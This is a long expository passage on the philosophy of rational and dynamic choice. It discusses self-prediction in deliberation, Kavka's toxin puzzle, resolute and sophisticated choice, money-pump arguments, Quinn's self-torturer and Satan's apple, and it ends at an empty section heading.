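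His argument uses bets. Suppose the professor is deciding today whether to accept or decline, and he prefers to decline. Someone offers him a ticket that pays $100 if he declines. He can buy the ticket and then decline, so he would gladly pay $99 for it and would lose nothing by paying $100. If we measure his probability by the price he would pay, he is certain that he will decline. But Levi thinks that something a person is certain she won't do is no longer an option for her, so declining is the professor's only option. The same would happen in every choice, so there would never be a bad option for principles of rational choice to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that people should assign probabilities to their own options while they deliberate.

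Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), replies that the professor's willingness to buy the ticket and decline doesn't show that he would buy the ticket on its own. If he had any doubt that he would decline, he would be foolish to risk $100 for no possible gain. Rabinowicz also points out that a bet on one's own action can give one a new reason to perform it, so the offer can change the probability it is supposed to measure. He concludes that bets are a poor way to measure beliefs about one's own future actions, but that people may still have such beliefs.

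The professor's predictions about his own choice may even be useful. If he thinks he is very unlikely to choose an option that also looks unattractive, he can spend less time considering it. And if he had good evidence yesterday about what he would choose this morning, he still has that evidence when he sits down to decide.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that a person who controls both the purchase and the action cannot have the doubt Rabinowicz describes. He accepts that someone could assign probabilities to her present options without contradicting herself. But he thinks they would be useless to her because she couldn't use them to calculate any expected value.

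In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects many of the main arguments for Levi's thesis and suggests several uses for such probabilities. A reply, *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), accepts some of his criticisms but argues that he overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis.

The professor doesn't need to wait for the outcome. Levi's thesis concerns the choice a person is making now, and the professor wants to predict one he will make next month. Levi explicitly allows that a person can predict her own later choices in the same way as she predicts other people's. Mr. S. and Nora, too, only had to predict later choices when they reasoned backwards from the end of a tree.

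One complication is that whether the professor writes depends partly on what he decides today. Suppose he thinks he has a 30 per cent chance of writing if he accepts, no chance if he declines, and a 15 per cent chance overall. These figures imply a 50 per cent chance that he accepts, which is a probability Levi says he shouldn't have. So if Levi is right, the professor shouldn't have the overall figure either. But to compare accepting with declining, he needs only the chance that he would write *if* he accepted, and Levi's thesis doesn't exclude such conditional probabilities.

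### Prediction as an evasion

Even if the professor can predict his failure, relying on the prediction may be a way of avoiding responsibility. Berislav Marušić (2013) approaches this worry through promises in *Promising against the Evidence*. People often promise to do difficult things, such as giving up smoking, despite evidence that they may well fail. Marušić argues that they need not be irrational or insincere, because when an action is up to us, our reasons for doing it help determine whether it is rational to believe we will do it. We can therefore sometimes rationally believe we will succeed, even against the evidence.

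On this view, the professor should ask whether the review is worth writing, not how often people like him finish their reviews. If it is worth writing, he can decide to write it and believe that he will. He needn't ignore his record. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler ask how a person can take evidence into account without turning her decision into an estimate of what she will do. Marušić answers that she should treat past failures as a sign of how difficult the task will be. So the professor might clear his diary for a week, or ask the editor for an early deadline.

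This is good advice for someone who gives up too easily. It is more dangerous for someone who really will fail, because believing that he will write the review doesn't get the book reviewed. If the true probability that he writes it is 30 per cent, accepting has an expected value of 3, whereas declining guarantees 6, and the book's author bears the loss.

In *Prediction and Decision* (draft, April 2026), Hieronymi answers Marušić by considering people who predict that they will do the right thing. Someone may decide to become a whistle-blower partly because she is confident that her resolve will hold under pressure, and nobody accuses her of evading responsibility. If she may rely on evidence that she is steadfast, it can't be wrong for the professor to rely on evidence that he is weak merely because that evidence concerns his own later decisions.

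Hieronymi also distinguishes being certain of something from having no influence over it. A patient may have a 30 per cent chance of developing a fatal illness whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but she can only plan around it. The whistle-blower is certain that she will stand firm, yet this still depends on her deciding to. Similarly, the professor can accept that writing is up to him even if he is almost sure that he won't do it.

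Hieronymi thinks Procrastinate should first look for a way to make himself write, such as a bet with a friend that gives him more to lose if he fails. If he can't find one, he should decline. Just resolving harder would be irresponsible when someone else will suffer if he fails. But she doesn't think declining leaves him blameless. She sees ordinary weakness of will in a person who can't count on their later self to do what they now think best. Hieronymi concedes that she may still owe Marušić an answer to his original problem about promising.

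Planning around a weakness can also become a way of profiting from it. Stephen White discusses this in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020, republished in a 2025 collection). Pierre's friend has told him an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly let this one out eventually, so he decides to tell it tonight, when it will make him popular. His prediction may be correct, but it doesn't justify telling the secret. White explains, in a passage Hieronymi quotes, that people are not permitted to use their expected wrongdoing to obtain benefits they would have to give up if they were better. Pierre's reasoning could be acceptable if he told the secret now because he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would do his friend far more harm.

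White's constraint answers part of the complaint that actualism lets the lazy off. It allows the professor to decline so that the book finds a reviewer who will finish, but not on the grounds that he would never write the review anyway and might as well enjoy his weekends. But the constraint doesn't rule out the murderer's killing one person if he does it only to stop himself from killing ten. He gains nothing from his vice, and his reasoning looks like that of the Pierre who limits the damage. Anyone who thinks he must not kill needs a different objection, for example that some acts are wrong even when they prevent worse ones.

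Suppose the professor accepts and the last day for writing arrives. His prediction was a good reason to decline the invitation, but it doesn't justify failing to write now. Writing is worth 10 and not writing is worth 0, so actualists and possibilists agree that he should write. If he says that he was never going to do it, he is treating a decision he is still making as something that happens to him, which Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith.

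## Sticking to a plan: the toxin puzzle and resolute choice

Professor Procrastinate could safely agree to review the book if deciding today to write the review ensured that he would write it next month. In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka published a puzzle about someone who would gain a fortune from such a decision. A billionaire offers Tess a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention, and if she has the intention, the money will be in her account in the morning. She keeps the money even if she then doesn't drink the toxin.

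Suppose Tess would give up $5,000 to avoid the day of pain.

| What happens | Money | Cost of the illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She intends to drink, and drinks | $1,000,000 | $5,000 | $995,000 |
| She intends to drink, then changes her mind | $1,000,000 | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| She never intends to drink, and doesn't | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She would prefer the second result, but she can't plan for it. If she means to change her mind tomorrow, then tonight she doesn't intend to drink, and the scanner will show this.

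### Why a sophisticated chooser gets nothing

Ken Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's reasoning. By tomorrow afternoon, Tess will either have the money or not, and drinking can't change that. She will then have no good reason to drink and a strong reason not to, and she knows this tonight. But nobody can intend to do something they believe they will have no good reason to do and a strong reason to avoid. So Tess can't form the intention, and she can't win the money.

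Backward induction gives the same result. At the last node, drinking would cost her $5,000 and gain her nothing, so she predicts that she won't drink.

Many people find this hard to accept, because they feel they could intend almost anything for a million dollars. Normally, a reason to intend something is also a reason to do it. Tess has an excellent reason to have the intention, but that reason comes from what Kavka called an autonomous effect, a benefit of the intention that doesn't depend on carrying it out.

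Unlike Nora and Owen, Tess doesn't expect her preferences to change, and she has no weakness like the professor's. She loses the million because she expects to act sensibly tomorrow. If she could sign a contract tonight that fined her $6,000 for not drinking, she would have a reason to drink and could sincerely intend to, but Kavka's rules forbid such outside help.

If Tess is resolute, she doesn't need it. She decides to drink, receives the money and drinks, which leaves her $995,000 better off than her sophisticated counterpart.

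### The case for being resolute

McClennen defended resolute choice at length in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He argued that a resolute person does better by her own preferences than a sophisticated one. Nora's day was worth 10 to her at noon if she was resolute and 6 if she was sophisticated. A sophisticated Nora might pay someone to make sure that she sat the exam, but if this cost her 1, her day would still be worth only 9. A resolute person avoids this expense because she can stick to her plan without being made to.

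This is a good reason to want to be resolute. But when the afternoon comes, Tess needs a reason to drink, and she has already received all the benefits of being resolute.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to supply that reason with a test for when to keep a plan. As Levy reports it, a person should abandon her plan only if she has reason to believe that carrying it out will leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it. Tess compares $995,000 with nothing, which is what she would have had without the plan, so she drinks. She makes this comparison in the afternoon, using the preferences she has then, so Gauthier doesn't have to give her midnight self any special authority.

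The test allows people to abandon some plans. If Tess learned in the morning that the toxin was deadly, drinking it would leave her worse off than if she had never made the plan, so she should pour it away. The test would also free people from carrying out many threats. Suppose a landlady sincerely threatens to sue a tenant over noise, although suing would cost her $3,000 and gain her nothing. If the noise continues despite the threat, suing would leave her $3,000 worse off than if she had never made it, so she shouldn't sue. Kavka's puzzle grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence, where a government may want to intend to retaliate even though it would have no reason to follow through.

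Levy agrees with Gauthier that intending to drink and then drinking is a better course than never intending to drink, but he denies that this makes the drinking rational. Gauthier judges a course of action by comparing its results with those of the alternative course. We should judge the act of drinking the same way, by comparing its results with those of not drinking, and drinking is $5,000 worse.

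Gauthier holds that people do better in the long run by sticking to the best courses of action than by choosing each act separately. Levy replies that this may be true even if some of the best courses include an irrational act. Tess would certainly benefit from believing that drinking the toxin is rational, because the belief would help her form the intention to drink it, but the belief could still be false.

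Tess might instead think of her intention as a promise to herself. Levy thinks this gives her no moral obligation to drink, since she made the promise only to get rich and harms nobody by breaking it. At most she has a practical reason to keep it, based on her overall interests, which now favour avoiding the pain.

Gauthier and Levy agree on every figure in the table, so calculation alone can't settle their dispute. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action and concluded that a rational player couldn't use the model, because the action it recommends is irrational.

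### Reasons not to reconsider

One can reject Gauthier's test and still think that resolutions matter. Michael Bratman defends sticking to plans against temptation, but Levy describes him as sympathetic to Kavka's view of the toxin. Bratman proposes that a person should consider how she will look back on her choice afterwards. If Owen has resolved to stop after one drink and now wants another, he can expect to be glad tomorrow if he stops and sorry if he doesn't, which supports keeping his resolution. But Tess can expect not to regret leaving the toxin alone, since she will be healthy and rich.

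The philosopher Richard Holton thinks the mistake is often to reconsider a resolution. On his account, people make resolutions partly to withstand desires they expect to have later. Temptation can also change a person's judgement about what would be best. Owen has to avoid reconsidering after his first drink because, if he does reconsider, he may sincerely conclude that he should have several more, and it may then even be rational for him to drink them.

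Holton defends this by assessing a general habit instead of a single choice. People who don't reconsider their resolutions when they meet the temptations they expected do better than people who reconsider every time. A sensible habit allows exceptions. If Nora resolves at noon to sit the exam and then develops a fever, she should reconsider, because she made the resolution to guard against tiredness, not illness.

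Levy counts Holton among the philosophers who think it can be rational to drink the toxin. A firm habit of not reconsidering could lead Tess to drink it in the afternoon. But she has less reason than Owen to rely on this habit, because nothing has distorted her judgement. If she reconsiders, she will see the situation as clearly as she did at midnight.

### A plan to refuse every offer

In the Upfront Money Pump, a sophisticated Mr. S. pays $60 at once to avoid ending up with B. A resolute Mr. S. can instead plan to refuse all three offers (A⁻, then B, then C), stick to that plan, and keep A for free.

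He has to act against his preferences only once, when he refuses C at the end, because he prefers C to A and no more offers follow. If he is going to refuse C, then refusing B or A⁻ earlier leads to A, which he prefers to both.

He could also plan to refuse A⁻ and B and then accept C. This time he needs resolve at the second offer, where he has to turn down B although he prefers it to C. Gauthier's test supports both plans because Mr. S. prefers both A and C to A⁻, which he would have ended up with if he had made no plan. It doesn't support a plan to take B, since he prefers A⁻ to B.

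The cycle makes it harder for Mr. S. to pick a plan. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz says that a resolute agent first looks for an outcome worth choosing from all those in the tree, then follows a path to it. If the cycle is benign, like Maurice's preferences between holidays, Mr. S. can find such an outcome, and it surely won't be A⁻. If the cycle is vicious, none of the outcomes is worth choosing, so he has no justified plan to be resolute about. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that every set of options contains at least one worth choosing, which implies that all cycles are benign.

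### Six ways to be resolute

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson complains that resolute choice sounds plausible only until someone explains how it works. He finds six explanations in the literature and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments. The table shows how each one applies when Mr. S. has refused A⁻ and B and the department head offers him C.

| Reading of resolve | What happens at the last offer |
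|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | He prefers C but follows his plan anyway and keeps A. |
| Revision | Adopting the plan changed his preferences, so he now prefers A. |
| Constraint | Adopting the plan removed his ability to accept C. |
| Second-order | He prefers C, but he also has a higher-level preference for being steadfast, and he acts on that. |
| Fine-grained | He prefers "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having abandoned it". |
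| Conservative | He follows a plan only as long as he doesn't prefer to abandon it, so he takes C. |

Gustafsson thinks the counter-preferential Mr. S. is plainly irrational. If Mr. S.'s preferences take account of everything he cares about and he still prefers C, he has no reason left to refuse it. Gauthier's test compares A with the A⁻ that Mr. S. would have had without a plan, and A is better. Gustafsson accepts that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan, but not to refuse C at the last offer, when the alternative to A is C, which Mr. S. prefers. A defender has to answer that whether a choice is rational depends on more than the person's preference among her remaining options, which means giving up separability.

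McClennen's explanation is closest to the revision reading. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen holds that committing to a plan changes how an agent evaluates the options at later nodes. When Mr. S. gets to the last offer, he thinks A is the better choice, so he has no temptation to resist. Gustafsson replies that if Mr. S. has to stop preferring C to A to escape the pump, his original preferences seem to have been at fault. But the change may last only as long as the plan. Someone who decides to skip dessert and then stops wanting it hasn't shown that it was irrational to want it.

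Gustafsson also objects that this changes the problem. If Mr. S. can refuse the first offer with or without revising his preferences, the tree should include both options, but the original includes only one. Once the other is added, an exploiter can make revising expensive. Suppose that revising his preferences would cost Mr. S. $100 worth of effort, while A⁻ costs him only $60. He would then rather pay the $60. A defender could answer that paying is then the cheapest way for him to keep his job, though Mr. S. lacks Priya's excuse that her preferences were going to change.

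Rabinowicz rejects the complaint about the extra option. He says it would be justified if choosing a plan and carrying it out were a single decision. But a resolute agent can still abandon the plan at each later node and has to decide again whether to follow it, so the tree remains the same.

The constraint reading rules out this answer because, on that reading, Mr. S. can't abandon his plan. Gustafsson thinks the reading is wrong about human abilities. People who have made a plan still seem able to depart from it, even if they never do. If a plan did remove the later options, adopting it would amount to using a commitment device that the original tree doesn't contain.

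On the second-order reading, Mr. S. prefers C, but his desire to be steadfast overrides this preference. Gustafsson answers that his overall preference should already include this desire, much as Steele and Stefánsson said about Nora's resolution. This turns the second-order reading into the fine-grained one, on which the outcomes include whether he kept to his plan.

The fine-grained Mr. S. never acts against his preferences and never has to change them. Gustafsson objects that Mr. S. has no good reason to care about his plan for its own sake. Merely having made the plan doesn't support keeping it. Nora could at least say that at noon she wanted to sit the exam. But even before the first offer, Mr. S. would have said he'd pick C over A if they were the only contracts left, so refusing C doesn't protect an earlier preference from a later one.

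He can reply that he also knew he would pay $60 at the start if he were the sort of person who would take C at the end. He gets the chance to keep A for free only if he would refuse C. Tess is in a similar position, since she gets her million only if she is someone who would drink. Mr. S. may not want C less than A, but he wants to be someone who refuses C. Gauthier and Levy disagree about whether that justifies his refusal, so anyone who thinks Tess should not drink the toxin has little reason to think Mr. S. should refuse C.

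The conservative reading doesn't help Mr. S., because he prefers to abandon his plan. It matters more to people who can't rank their options, since they can often keep to a plan without acting against any preference. Gustafsson agrees that they may do so but denies that they must, because it is hard to see why dropping a plan would be irrational for someone who doesn't prefer following it to dropping it.

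### Can the past give you a reason?

Gustafsson compares a lost opportunity to a sunk cost. Suppose a man has paid $30 to see a play and the first half bored him. The $30 is gone whether he stays or leaves, so it gives him no reason to stay. In the standard money pump, Mr. S. reaches the last offer holding B and can swap it for A⁻. He may dislike paying for a job he once had for nothing, but he can no longer have A for free. If he keeps B just to avoid being a money pump, he ends up with a contract he likes less than A⁻.

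This comparison fits the end of the Upfront Money Pump less well. If Mr. S. has refused the first two offers, he still has A and has lost nothing, so he isn't refusing C to make up for a loss. Gustafsson can say only that Mr. S.'s plan no longer matters, which a defender of resolute choice would dispute.

Everyone agrees that history can matter. Levy mentions that a person may have reason to keep a promise because she made it, or to accept blame because she behaved badly. Gustafsson can fit such reasons into his theory by describing the outcomes more fully. "Going home after breaking a promise to a friend" is a different outcome from "going home", and a rational person may care about the difference. He doesn't treat private plans this way, because he thinks a rational person would be indifferent to whether she had kept to one. So Gustafsson needs both separability and this further claim about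 what it is rational to care about to rule out Mr. S.'s loyalty to his plan.

Money-pump arguments don't need to assume that agents lack memory. A common complaint is that they do, because an agent who remembers where he started can simply refuse to finish in a worse version of the same place. The book chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* supports part of this complaint, since it argues that a person can't carry out an earlier plan without memory. But even if a sophisticated Mr. S. remembers every offer and every plan he made, he still takes C at the last offer because he prefers it. Separability also lets him use the past as evidence. If he remembers that the department head has broken his word before, he may doubt that C is really on offer. It does exclude treating a past option as a reason in its own right when that option makes no difference to what he can still get.

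*On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects the principle on more radical grounds. It holds that agents succeed in some decision problems only if they choose partly for the sake of what would happen in branches they are no longer in, an approach known as updatelessness. An updateless Tess would drink because a policy of drinking is what earns the money, even though she already has it. The post also claims that Gustafsson's case against resolute choice depends on separability. This is true of his objection to acting against one's preferences, but not of his objection to the constraint reading, because a person could reject separability and still deny that making a plan takes away her ability to break it.

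Rabinowicz thinks both sides expect too much of rationality. As he argued about the couple with the car, whether a decision is rational depends on what the person believes and values when she makes it, not on whether she can control her later decisions. People have this control to different degrees, usually more over an hour than over a year, and they can train it.

He therefore proposes a compromise that he calls wise choice. A wise chooser considers only the plans she expects she would carry out if she adopted them, and picks the best of those. If Nora knows that her noon resolutions usually survive until four, she can go to the class and sit the exam. If she knows that they don't, she should stay at home with her book. Where she is unsure, we can extend his proposal with a probability. If *r* is the chance that she would keep her resolution, the class is worth

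10*r* + 4(1 − *r*)

to her at noon. Reading is worth 6, so she should go to the class if *r* is more than one third.

Mr. S. can choose in the same way. He should decide to keep A and refuse the first offer if he expects to stand by that decision, but pay the $60 if he expects to give in when the department head offers him C. Gustafsson would add that in the first case Mr. S. is relying on himself to do something irrational at the last offer. Rabinowicz can disagree, because if the plan has changed how Mr. S. evaluates the two contracts by then, Mr. S. will be acting on the values he has at the time.

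## Many small gains that add up to a loss: the self-torturer and Satan's apple

Mr. S. can lose money in three trades, each of which obviously changes his job. In a longer series, a person can come to harm through steps so small that refusing any one of them seems pointless. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. The dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he can turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, or leave it alone. He can never turn it down. At the start of each week he may try out different settings before the dial returns to where it was.

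At each setting, the next one feels no worse and comes with another $10,000, so he prefers it. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. But the pain at 1,000 is so bad that he would give back all $10 million to return to 0. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) adds that the pain need not be intense at any one moment to be this bad, because it will last for the rest of the man's life. His preferences form a cycle of 1,001 settings, and each preference seems as reasonable as the coffee drinker's.

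A doctor could complete the pump by offering, at the highest setting, to switch the device off in exchange for the whole fortune plus one dollar. The self-torturer would surely accept. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he would be back where he started but one dollar poorer.

Most people have faced a milder version of the problem. White passes a doughnut shop on his way to the train. On any given day, one doughnut would make almost no difference to his weight or health, however many he has already eaten, but he wouldn't like the result of eating one every day.

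If the self-torturer refuses the first step, he is safe but seems too cautious, because ten steps would bring him $100,000 and he may be unable to tell setting 10 from no current at all. If he never refuses, he ends up at setting 1,000. So he has to refuse somewhere, and wherever he does, he turns down $10,000 to avoid a change he can't feel.

Foresight does not always stop the self-torturer from reaching the top setting. Suppose he will get exactly 1,000 weekly offers, whether or not he accepts them. In the last week he would move up, wherever the dial stood. So in the week before, he can predict that he will finish two settings higher if he moves up and one setting higher if he stays put. He prefers the higher of two neighbouring settings, so he would move up then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, because a single refusal would only mean finishing one setting lower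 with $10,000 less. A sophisticated self-torturer therefore goes all the way to 1,000, much as Mr. S. accepted every swap when the department head kept repeating his offers.

If a refusal ended the offers, he would stop sooner, but his stopping point would depend, rather strangely, on how far the dial went. Suppose for simplicity that he prefers the higher of two settings unless the higher one is above 300 and at least 100 steps above the other. From any setting between 901 and 999 he would go on to 1,000. At 900 he would stop, because going on would lead him to 1,000, which is 100 steps higher. From 801 to 899 he would go on to 900, at 800 he would stop, and so on down to 300. Starting from 0, he would stop at 300 with $3 million. Now add ten more settings at the top of the dial. His stopping points become 910, 810 and so on down to 310 and 210, so he stops at 210 with $2.1 million. He ends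 up with $900,000 less because of ten added settings that he would never have come near.

### Picking a point and keeping to it

Quinn's answer is that the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. To choose one, he can compare settings that are far enough apart for him to tell the difference, such as every fiftieth one. White borrows a rule for this from the philosopher Erik Carlson. The self-torturer should compare settings at the smallest spacing at which he can clearly tell that his preference reverses, and plan to stop at the highest of these that he prefers to every lower one. If the spacing is 50, and he prefers 300 to every lower setting he compares but prefers some lower setting to 350, he should plan to stop at 300.

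When he reaches 300, he can have another $10,000 for moving to 301, and he still can't feel the difference. Quinn holds that a reasonable strategy still binds if it correctly anticipated all the facts, including facts about preferences. Nothing at 300 surprises the self-torturer, so on this view he has no grounds for changing his mind. But he made the plan to avoid terrible pain, which one more step won't cause. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, imagine someone who plans to stop at 25 but prefers 26 when she gets there and stops at 26 instead, and it is hard to say what she did wrong.

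Bratman's answer is that the self-torturer can expect to regret abandoning his plan, because keeping to it is his best chance of staying off the slippery slope. This is a good answer for anyone who can't trust himself to stop at 301. If he would give up his whole $3 million to avoid reaching the top setting, then a one-in-300 chance that breaking his plan would lead there is enough to outweigh the $10,000. But if he knows he will stop after one extra step, Bratman's answer gives him no reason to refuse that step.

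White raises a different objection, about a self-torturer who never makes a plan. He assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week, and ends up at 1,000. He hasn't broken a plan, yet he has clearly gone wrong. White thinks failing to plan isn't his main mistake, because a man who made no plan but happened to stop at 300 would have avoided the main mistake.

White therefore proposes that the self-torturer choose as if he had made a sensible plan, whether or not he made one. He may move up only if that step could have been part of a plan that was reasonable to adopt at the start. Since no reasonable plan went beyond 300, he should refuse 301.

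The proposal applies to everyone who wears the device, but it counts options the self-torturer has already passed up against his next step. Suppose a newcomer has the same money, starts at 300 and will get only one offer, to move to 301. White lets the newcomer accept, but the self-torturer must refuse the same offer because he could once have stopped at a setting he prefers to 301. Anyone who accepts separability will say that this earlier setting no longer matters because it is no longer available. White replies that the self-torturer knew from the start which choices he would face, so he is responsible for the whole course of action as well as for each step.

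### Does some step make a real difference?

Other philosophers think the self-torturer should give up one of his preferences. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy (1997) and Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore (2006) defended replies of this kind. If every setting felt exactly like the one before it, setting 1,000 would feel exactly like setting 0. Since it doesn't, at least one step must change how he feels, even if he can't detect the change by comparing the two settings directly.

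The self-torturer may be able to detect the difference between adjacent settings indirectly. Suppose he can tell setting 40 from no current, but can't tell 39 from no current. Then he could discover a difference between 39 and 40 during a week's free trial, even if he can't tell them apart by switching between them. So two settings he can't tell apart don't necessarily feel the same. This doesn't yet show that the difference between 39 and 40 is worth $10,000.

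A simple calculation is supposed to fill that gap. The pain at 1,000 is worse for him than $10 million is good. If we divide that pain among 1,000 steps, the average step does him more than $10,000 worth of harm, so at least one step harms him more than its payment benefits him. The early steps may still be worth taking, because his first million dollars will probably do more for him than his tenth. He should stop when the harm from a step exceeds the benefit of the payment, for the same ordinary reason that he should refuse to overpay for a car.

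But the calculation assumes that each step does a separate amount of harm, and that these amounts add up to the harm of the whole. Schick rejected that assumption for trades, and someone who doubts that preferences must be transitive can reject it here. White, like Tenenbaum and Raffman, holds that the self-torturer could rationally take the higher of any two neighbouring settings if that were the only choice he faced. White says that denying this amounts to denying that there is a puzzle. That may be so, but the critics would be happy to deny that there is one.

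They can also explain why every step looks harmless when one isn't. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet taking enough grains does. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, and few of them conclude that a single grain is a heap. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that if the self-torturer's case is only another instance of this paradox, it gives us no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman try to show that the case is different, and Elson thinks they fail. If he is right, "one more step is always worth $10,000" is as suspect as "one grain never matters", even though nobody can point to the step that makes it false.

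### Blaming the series instead of a step

Tenenbaum and Raffman accept the self-torturer's preferences as they are. They think he has a vague project of living a life reasonably free of pain. Writing a good book is a project of the same kind. An author has to spend many mornings at her desk, but she could skip any one of them and still write the book. If she never writes, she fails to take the means to her own end. Similarly, the self-torturer who goes to 1,000 is irrational because of his whole series of choices, though no single choice in it has to be irrational.

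They also explain why he may stop. His project can succeed only if he refuses the money at some point, so he is permitted to refuse it on any given occasion, even though accepting looks better when he considers that choice alone.

White objects that this permission is too generous. Suppose a nuclear plant near a philosopher's office starts leaking radiation. She could stay and work on her article, which is one of her vague projects, or go home and finish it there just as easily. Staying would probably shorten her life. She has to work at her desk sometimes, but that hardly makes it reasonable to do so now. So Tenenbaum and Raffman need to say when a project permits a choice that looks worse. A natural restriction would require the self-torturer to take the money every time, because the money is a real gain and one refusal makes no appreciable difference to his comfort.

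The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether the self-torturer has a vague project. It argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, so more pain is always worse and there is no blurry level at which a life becomes comfortable enough. On that view each step may do a little harm, and the earlier calculation about average harm applies.

Andreou also accepts the cycle, but she thinks ranking options in pairs doesn't tell us everything about how well they serve a person. The self-torturer may also judge some settings good and others terrible. No two neighbouring settings need fall clearly into different categories, but if he ends with a terrible life when he could have had a good one, he has served his own concerns badly. This explains what is wrong with ending at setting 1,000 without finding fault with any of his preferences. It is less helpful to him at setting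 300, where the next setting is about as good as the one he has.

### Satan's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) reject verdicts on a whole series of choices because people make decisions one at a time, and a rule that applied only to series could never move anyone to act. They hold that a person whose individual choices are all rational is beyond criticism, even in a case where those choices lead to disaster.

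Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever ones she wants. She can stay in the Garden of Eden unless she takes infinitely many. Her preferences contain no cycle, since she wants above all to stay and, after that, to eat as much apple as possible.

Satan asks Eve to consider the first piece by itself. If she takes only finitely many of the others, she can add the first piece and still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave whether or not she takes the first. Either way, she is better off with the extra piece. The same argument applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and loses the Garden.

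Arntzenius and colleagues think that if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, the fact that each piece is worth adding doesn't mean she should take every piece. Similar reasoning does work for someone choosing an outfit, if his green trousers go better than his other trousers with everything he owns. If he has finitely many outfits, one of them is at least as good as any other, and the best ones must include the green trousers. But Eve has no best selection, because whatever finite number of pieces she takes, one more would have been better, and taking all of them is worse than taking none.

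If she decides about the pieces one by one, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour, her situation depends on how her choices affect each other. If she can bind herself, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she believes taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse it.

That influence would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose that after refusing the first piece she still had a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later one, independently of the others. Over an endless series, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

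The troubling case arises when Eve is sure that her present choice doesn't influence her later ones. She can then treat those choices as fixed, and Satan's argument is sound at every step. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece and lose the Garden. A plan to stop after a million pieces wouldn't help, because she could break it and would have good reason to take the next piece.

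To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. No adviser can affect what the others do, so each should take his piece for her. None of them has reasoned badly, but their combined choices get Eve thrown out. On this account, she suffers only because she can't bind herself, and that inability is not a fault in her rationality.

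Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the idea that a disaster doesn't count against a decision rule if binding would have prevented it, and argues that this idea has surprising implications for other debates. The idea matters for money pumps because Mr. S. pays $60 in the Upfront Money Pump only because he can't bind himself to refuse C. If being unable to bind herself excuses Eve, he can ask why the same inability doesn't excuse him.

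Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) point out in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that agents like Eve are open to a money pump, although their preferences have no obvious defect. They conclude that if no solution to such cases works, money-pump arguments are invalid. If being exploitable were enough to make cyclic preferences irrational, it would also make a preference for more apple irrational.

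### Gustafsson's answer

*Money-Pump Arguments* answers this objection with the endless series of dollar offers. Suppose Ruth starts with A. If she ever refuses a dollar, the offers stop and she keeps A and the dollars she has collected. If she never refuses, she gives all the dollars back and pays the fee, which leaves her with A⁻.

Gustafsson first shows that rationality can't require her to accept every offer. His proof works even though there is no last offer from which to start a backward induction.

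1. Suppose that rationality does require her to accept every offer.
2. At the first offer, she can then predict that if she accepts, she will accept all the others too.
3. Accepting would therefore leave her with A⁻, and refusing would leave her with A.
4. She prefers A, so accepting the first offer is irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

This leaves open whether she is *permitted* to accept every offer. To rule that out, Gustafsson adds a cautious form of backward induction, on which it is irrational to choose one option over another if some rationally permitted way of continuing from the first leads to a result worse than every rationally permitted result of the second. If Ruth were permitted to accept every offer, then accepting the first dollar could lead to A⁻ through permitted choices. Refusing it leads only to A, which is better. So she is not permitted to accept the first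 dollar, and therefore not permitted to accept every offer.

The proof works for Ruth because a refusal ends the offers, but Eve's offers continue even if she refuses one. Suppose we replace the pieces of her apple with coins worth 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, which add up to a dollar, and fine her two dollars if she takes infinitely many. If Eve expects to take all the later coins whatever she does now, refusing the first one leaves her with the fine and one coin fewer. The third step of the proof therefore fails. She takes every coin and ends up a dollar poorer, when she could have kept her money by refusing them all. So if Arntzenius and colleagues are right about choices that don't influence each other, a person with sound preferences can still be exploited through an endless series of offers.

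They conclude that arguments from a sure loss have no force in infinite cases. A defender of money pumps can accept this and still use finite ones. If Ruth faced a series with a last offer, she could work back from it and would never pay for what she could have kept for free, because her preferences rank all the results in a single order. Mr. S. loses money in a tree with only three offers, so the difference between him and Ruth doesn't depend on an infinite series.

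Ruth can't avoid missing out on a dollar, even with an exit. Gustafsson therefore counts only payments for something the agent could have kept by walking away from all the offers. This keeps the argument from proving too much, though a critic may wonder why being a dollar short should matter only when the agent could have kept the dollar.

### Where should she stop?

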